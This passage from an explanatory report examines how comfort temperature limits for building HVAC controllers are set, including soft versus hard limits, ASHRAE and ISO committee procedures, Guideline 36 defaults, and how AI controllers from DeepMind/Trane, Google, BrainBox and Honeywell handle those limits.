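Conventional controllers can also run close to a comfort limit. In the Brussels house, the conventional controller aims for only 0.2 K above the lower limit, so the problem exists there even without an optimizer. Switching to an optimizer makes a bigger difference in an office where somebody had set the thermostat to the middle of the range.

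There is little evidence from occupied buildings. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers and found few field demonstrations. Still, the tendency follows from the objective, so an engineer should expect it in any building where the controller minimizes only energy use. It is a particular problem for limits based on PMV, which predicts occupants' votes less well away from neutral.

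An engineer can keep the room from settling at the edge of the comfort band by penalizing discomfort inside the band too. *Building2Building* uses a reward with no band, which penalizes the square of the distance from a target temperature, so small departures add little penalty and large ones add a lot. The room then settles where the energy saved by moving another tenth of a degree from the target no longer outweighs the added penalty. This reduces the harm from a badly placed limit, but it requires a target temperature as well as a weight, and researchers disagree about the target too.

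### Protecting occupants or pricing the limit

The main argument for hard limits is that the owner of an office keeps the money saved on cooling, while the staff put up with the heat. Under a soft limit, when that happens can depend on the price of electricity. If the weight is 15 cents per K h and electricity costs 25 cents per kWh, the office in the first example stays at 26 °C, because the first degree above it saves only 12.5 cents per K h. If the price doubles during a heatwave, the same degree saves 25 cents per K h, and the controller lets the room warm up when the staff most need cooling.

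A single weight can also undervalue people in shared rooms. One kelvin-hour in an office with 40 people affects 40 times as many people as in a private office, but the formula adds the same penalty for both unless the engineer multiplies the weight by the number of people present. The competition the Ljubljana team used adjusts its score for occupancy. A hard limit protects both rooms equally without this correction.

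Supporters of soft limits can reply that a hard limit also involves a trade-off between energy and comfort, but a hidden one. In the Brussels house, the last improvements in comfort took about 13 kWh per K h even with a perfect forecast. Using that much energy to stay within a limit makes sense if crossing it causes harm, but much less sense for a comfort limit, since the standard model can't reliably tell 25.9 °C from 26.1 °C. Running the controller at several weights shows how much energy each improvement takes. A manager can show these figures to the occupants, who may prefer to spend the money on fans.

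This advantage exists only if somebody looks at the list. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that researchers usually report a single weight, which tells readers little unless they know whether energy use changes quickly with the weight in that range. If a software developer picks the weight by trial and nobody publishes it, occupants have neither a guarantee of comfort nor a known trade-off between comfort and energy use that they could dispute.

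Engineers can combine hard limits and weighted costs. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller that takes air quality out of the reward and enforces it separately, so the controller can't accept poor ventilation to save energy. Engineers could treat temperature similarly, with a soft limit for comfort and a hard limit a few degrees further out to protect health.

For comfort, a soft limit with a published weight and a cap on the violation seems the better choice, because the evidence for exactly where the limit should be is too weak to justify enforcing it under all circumstances. But a better weight won't correct a limit set at the wrong temperature. If the people in the office are already too warm at 25.9 °C, neither the hard nor the soft limit registers a violation, so neither triggers cooling.

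## Who sets the limits in working buildings

A wrong temperature limit stays in place until someone with the authority to change it learns that it is wrong. In most buildings, several people share that authority, and the occupants have the least of it.

A leased American office might start cooling at 24 °C in summer. The table traces that number from the comfort standard to the desk.

| Who | What they can change | Record | Who can object |
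|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee | The range that counts as comfortable | Drafts, comments, votes and replies | Anyone, in writing |
| Code official or green certifier | Whether the building has to meet the standard | Permit or certificate file | The owner |
| Landlord and tenant company | The temperatures promised in the lease | The contract | Either party, but not the tenant's staff |
| Design engineer | The setpoint, and the clothing and activity behind it | Design documents | The client |
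| Controls contractor | The value in the control program | Control sequence and handover report | The engineer, until handover |
| Software vendor | The limits given to the optimizer | Configuration file | The customer |
| Facility manager | Almost any setting, on any day | Sometimes a log entry | The tenant company |
| Occupant | A few degrees at the wall thermostat, if there is one and it is unlocked | Sometimes a log of overrides | Colleagues, in person |

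The law has little influence on the setpoint. American model building codes require heating that can keep occupied rooms at 20 °C, but they set no summer maximum for offices. LEED, the US Green Building Council's certificate, gives credit for designing to Standard 55. A new building is certified on its design, so a manager can normally change the setpoint two years later without putting the certificate at risk.

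A lease can set the temperature limits. If the landlord has promised to keep the office between 22 and 24 °C during working hours, a building manager who wants to try 25.5 °C needs the tenant company's agreement, even if most of the staff would prefer the warmer room. An employee who is cold at 22 °C has no rights under the lease, because it is a contract between the landlord and the tenant company.

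The engineer's reasons for a temperature limit usually don't reach the contractor. Standard 55 requires the designer to document the clothing and activity of each representative occupant, and to explain why anyone doesn't count as representative. The contractor needs only the temperature. Without the reasons, a bad assumption can go unnoticed, such as the winter clothing assumed in the original setpoints of the building where Erickson and Cerpa tested occupant voting.

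Records and rights of appeal also get weaker towards the bottom of the table. Someone who objects to 24 °C at their own desk may never get a reply, while any member of the public who objects to a draft of Standard 55 is entitled to a written one with reasons.

### How the committees decide

*Procedures for ASHRAE Standards Actions* (ASHRAE, 2026) requires a committee to have at least five voting members. They sit as individuals, with no more than one from any company, although some committees also admit representatives of trade associations, government agencies or public interest groups. The rules sort members into interest categories, which must include at least "producer", "user" and "general". No category may hold a majority or, for safety-related standards, more than a third.

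A change to a standard needs approval from a majority of all voting members, not just those at the meeting. The committee publishes the draft for comment, for as little as 30 days if it is a short addendum. It must try to resolve each objection and must tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If a member votes against a change and gives a reason, the other members see the objection and may change their votes before the result becomes final.

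Objectors who remain unsatisfied can appeal, and some succeed. Minutes from ASHRAE (2024) describe an appeal against an addendum to its green-building standard. The appeals panel upheld the appeal in part, and the addendum went back to its committee. But appeals mainly concern procedure, so an office worker could not win one just by showing that 24 °C is too cold.

By September 2025 the Standard 55 committee had two voting members left, too few to do business. ASHRAE's *Standards Project Liaison Subcommittee (SPLS) Minutes* (2025) list eight appointments that brought it to ten voting members, with five users, four general members and one producer. The new voters include Schiavon and Tartarini, who questioned PMV's accuracy in a study. Arens, who questioned the tightest comfort category in a study, joined as a non-voting member.

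ISO 7730 belongs to an ISO committee on the ergonomics of the physical environment, whose members are national standards bodies with one vote each. These bodies nominate the experts who write the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Workers who want to comment have to go through their country's standards body, and only a national body can appeal.

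The European committee behind EN 16798-1 has a similar structure, but the final vote gives larger countries more weight. National standards bodies then have to adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflict with it. European consumer and trade-union organizations can take part in the committees' work without a vote, a role that ASHRAE's rules don't guarantee. However, these organizations have limited staff time and may not spend it on office temperatures.

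### For and against expert consensus

The best argument for these committees is that comfort is easy to get wrong. Someone has to know that a fan changes which temperatures are comfortable, that a wall sensor misses the heat from a window, and that one program's PMV isn't the same as another's. A facility manager can't be expected to work this out alone. In ASHRAE's own account of public review, Jim Vallort, then an ASHRAE vice president, said the process produces a document that has been "rigorously examined, questioned and defended". The 2025 appointments support this claim, since leading critics of PMV now vote on the standard that uses it.

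The main weakness is that a process open to everyone attracts mostly people whose jobs depend on it. ASHRAE generally uses "user" to mean someone who uses the standard or the product, such as a consulting engineer, rather than an occupant of the building. The categories can also overlap. Minutes from ASHRAE (2025) describe this problem on the air-filter committee, where some members count as users because they distribute filters and as producers because they also manufacture them.

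ASHRAE doesn't require committee members to join the society, and its rules forbid undue financial barriers, but taking part still requires time. According to the September 2025 minutes, the chair of the committee on home ventilation turned down four applicants because, as far as the chair knew, they had never attended a meeting or been involved in the work. Choosing people who already take part is a sensible way to find committed members, but it would exclude almost any ordinary tenant.

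Standard 55 defines comfort as a state of mind, but its committee has no category for occupants. Other ASHRAE committees do have a place for them. The committee on air quality in aircraft has a passenger among its 18 voting members. The committee on ventilation in commercial buildings has one seat out of 23 for an "owner/operator/occupant", although these three groups often disagree about who should pay for fresh air.

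Adding one occupant to the committee would help less than it seems, because one person can't represent the occupants of millions of offices. Survey data from many buildings would be better evidence, and the committee's academics already collect it. An occupant member could still ask questions that engineers tend to skip, such as what someone should do when the room meets the standard but they are cold.

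### Guideline 36 and the life of a default

ASHRAE's Guideline 36 probably affects more thermostats directly than the comfort standard does. It contains control sequences for HVAC systems, so contractors don't each have to write their own. The designer is supposed to supply the temperatures, but the guideline provides defaults for designers who have no particular reason to choose others.

In the 2021 edition, the default setpoints for an ordinary occupied zone are 21 °C for heating and 24 °C for cooling. When the zone is empty, they are 16 °C and 32 °C. If the thermostat lets occupants adjust the temperature, the program by default keeps the heating setpoint between 18 and 22 °C and the cooling setpoint between 22 and 27 °C. The program can also raise the cooling setpoint by up to about 2 °C to cut the building's electricity demand.

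These are reasonable starting values. The 5 °F gap (in the original units) between the heating and cooling setpoints matches the separation that American energy codes require thermostats to be able to provide. But the cooling setpoint of 24 °C is at the cool end of Standard 55's summer range, about a degree cooler than what feels neutral to someone at a desk in light clothes.

The committee responsible for the guideline has 22 voting members. Nine are producers, the largest group, while the Standard 55 committee has only one producer. The committee needs people who know what equipment can do, and their presence isn't evidence that manufacturers chose the defaults to suit themselves. Minutes from ASHRAE (2024) show that the guideline's addenda go out for public review, so anyone can comment on changes. However, changing the guideline doesn't change the thousands of buildings that contractors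 have already programmed.

Several things keep a default in place once a building is using it. Managers avoid blame by leaving the setpoint at 24 °C, because one who raises it to 25.5 °C gets blamed for every complaint that week. The setting is undated, so nothing prompts a review when a new tenant moves in. Other equipment may also have been adjusted to suit it. *From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a learning controller installed in working buildings, notes that engineers typically tune the ordinary loops for chilled-water valves once, at commissioning.

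A default can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would show it was wrong. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane met this problem when they tried to train a controller on a building's past records. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report that the old rules had kept many settings the same throughout, so the model learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the building's load. Similarly, the records of an office that has always started cooling at 24 °C contain nothing about how people would feel at 25.5 °C.

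### What commercial controllers do with the limits

Companies that sell AI for buildings write much more about energy than about who chooses the comfort limits. The table compares four systems, using the developers' papers for the first two, a company announcement for the third and a trade-press report for the fourth.

| System | Who supplies the limits | Can the AI change them? | What happens on a violation | Occupant survey |
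|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Google and Trane field tests (2021) | Facility managers, Trane and the developers | No, but people relaxed some during the tests | Small ones tolerated; after a larger one, the old program takes over | None reported |
| Google's Smart Buildings benchmark | The building's existing setpoints | No | A penalty in the reward, up to a maximum | None; occupant feedback suggested for later |
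| BrainBox AI's new controller, under Trane (2026) | Not stated; "predefined" for each building | Not stated, though "predefined" suggests not | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Honeywell's Forge Cognition (2026) | Not stated | Not stated; operators choose how much autonomy it has | Not stated; operators can override it at any time | None mentioned |

The DeepMind tests are by far the most fully documented. The AI controlled the chiller plant, which supplies cold water to the air-conditioning system, and had to stay within 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on sensor measurements. The paper's examples concern quantities such as water temperature and flow, so the AI affected the people in the rooms only indirectly.

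Writing those limits down was hard because facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but nobody had ever asked them for a complete list. Some of the limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. The ordinary program sometimes did things that the AI's limits forbade, so the team worked with Trane to relax those limits. The AI never changed a limit, but its results influenced which ones people looked at again. The paper gives no example of an occupant's complaint leading anyone to tighten a limit.

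If the AI broke a limit by more than the permitted amount, the building went back to its old program, and an operator had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. This arrangement is good for protecting equipment, but how well it protects people depends on whether the limits match their needs.

Whoever calibrates the sensors also has some authority over the limits. The AI once found that a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. The 45 °F limit applied at the shared sensor, so the AI set the chiller to 47 °F. That was correct if the chiller's sensor was faulty, but if the shared sensor was reading low, the water was 2 °F too warm even though the log showed full compliance.

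Luo and colleagues say the system saved energy while keeping occupants equally comfortable, because it stayed within the managers' limits about as often as the old program did. That shows equal compliance but does not establish equal comfort. The AI and the old program alternated daily for three months, so a one-question survey each afternoon would have been an easy way to compare comfort directly and fairly. The savings are also better established than the system's wider use, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the evidence comes from two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

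*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a 30-day trial of a learning controller in a home, where the occupants were given a survey to fill in whenever they felt uncomfortable. They filled it in three times, first on the second day, when the house had cooled down. The controller's estimated saving was about 21% in an analysis based on outdoor temperature alone, but 8% in one based on the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. Part of the apparent saving may therefore have come from keeping the house cooler, so savings figures need to be reported with a measurement of comfort.

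### Old setpoints as the definition of comfort

*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) presents Google's benchmark, built from records of 11 North American buildings. Its first rule for measuring comfort is that "setpoints define the comfort standards". A controller gets no penalty while an occupied room is between its existing heating and cooling setpoints. The controller can change the temperature of the hot water and the supply air, but not the room setpoints. The operator chooses how much comfort, cost and carbon count in the reward.

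This makes sense for a benchmark, because the data included temperature records but no comfort votes. It also means that a controller trained on an overcooled building will learn to overcool it more efficiently. The paper reports no results from running a trained controller in the buildings, so nobody yet knows how occupants would react.

The benchmark's penalty levels off when a room gets very uncomfortable, which leaves little incentive to correct a room that is already far outside its limits. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that fixed this with a penalty that grows steadily up to 5 K outside the band and faster after that. The Ljubljana team's experiments came from this competition.

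The organizers fixed the same weights on comfort, cost and carbon for every building, which is necessary for a fair contest. They plan to invite the best teams to live trials at four sites. If more operators adopt the winning software after the trials, the comfort weight of 0.6 could become another default that they keep without knowing why it was chosen.

### Where the announcements are silent

Trane Technologies announced in August 2026 that its BrainBox AI laboratory had developed a predictive controller that uses a neural network to learn how a building's temperature changes over time. According to the company, early testing showed energy savings of up to 19%, just over three percentage points more than BrainBox's existing software. Each building can have its own comfort range, and the system maintains "predefined comfort parameters". Trane doesn't say in the announcement who defines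 these parameters or what happens when the controller fails to maintain them. The company describes the work as exploratory and plans field trials next, so there is still time to add occupant surveys.

Honeywell's Forge Cognition is closer to ordinary use. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports pilots at six places, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University. The system's AI agents sort alarms, predict equipment faults and test operating changes in a simulation of the building. Customers can run the system in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode. Operators can override it at any time, which is valuable, but they aren't the occupants who feel the effects. The article mentions maintaining comfort but gives no limit or way of measuring it.

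Even if a company's press release doesn't mention a policy, the contract or setup screen may well specify who enters the comfort range. But occupants seldom see either, and academic publications don't provide the missing information. In *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed practical deployments and concluded that they lacked both systematic ethical analysis and long-term studies.

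### Proposals for sharing the authority

The cheapest reform would be to publish the limits. A notice by the lifts or a page on the staff website could give the comfort band, the clothing it assumes, the weight given to comfort, if any, and the name of the person who can change them. Trane already promises reports that help users and building managers understand what determines its controller's actions. Minutes from ASHRAE (2025) describe a proposed standard, 231P, a common digital language for passing control logic from designers to installers. If the reasons for a setpoint were included in the same file, the contractor would be less likely to lose them.

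Publishing a bad limit doesn't correct it, so occupants also need a way to force a review. The US Green Building Council tried to provide one in its 2009 rating system, which offered a credit to owners who agreed to survey occupants 6 to 18 months after they moved in, and to draw up a plan to fix the problem if more than 20% were dissatisfied.

The weakness of ASHRAE's new survey rule is its fixed trigger, which calls for a review when 20% of respondents are dissatisfied. In a building with 1,000 occupants, the rule requires at least 88 replies. With that many, the survey will fail to reach the trigger about one time in eight if 25% of the occupants are really dissatisfied, and will set off a needless review about one time in eleven if only 15% are. Those odds are tolerable. The bigger problem is that the trigger would put many buildings under permanent review, since 38% of respondents were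 dissatisfied in Parkinson and colleagues' survey of American offices.

The survey should therefore also ask whether people want the office warmer or cooler, so that reviewers can tell whether the setpoint is wrong or people want different temperatures.

In the Google benchmark paper, Goldfeder and colleagues suggest letting the software respond directly to complaints. A "too cold" report would raise the heating setpoint slightly, and the setpoint would then drift back to its original value. This gives quick relief without a meeting, but even a hundred identical complaints would not change the original value. The software should at least count the complaints and send the total to someone who can change that value.

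Expiry dates on setpoints would deal with defaults that nobody remembers choosing. Alizamir and colleagues suggested something similar for thermostat holds in homes. No standards body appears to have proposed it for whole buildings, although ASHRAE normally has to revise or reaffirm its own standards every five years. A setpoint could lapse after three years, or when a new tenant arrives, unless the manager renews it with a recent survey. The program would need a safe fallback in case the manager forgets, such as the standard's range for the season.

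Limits that protect health should never lapse, which is one reason to make different people responsible for health limits and comfort limits. Building engineers already do this for fresh air. ASHRAE has separate standards and committees for ventilation and comfort. Goldfeder and colleagues leave air quality out of the controller's reward but propose enforcing a minimum when a controller is used in a real building. Their formula, from the ventilation standard, requires 5 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute for each person in an office, plus 0.06 for each square foot. Ten people in 2,000 square feet (186 m²) therefore need 170 cubic feet a minute, about 80 litres a second, regardless of the price of electricity. The Smart Buildings Challenge also enforces minimum airflow but only penalizes discomfort.

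For temperature, a safety officer or public health authority could set the outer limits, and the facility manager could adjust the comfort band inside them after consulting the occupants. The Standard 55 committee, as it stood in September 2025, would be a poor choice to set the outer limits because users held half of its votes and general members another 40%, both above the one-third maximum in ASHRAE's rules for safety-related standards.
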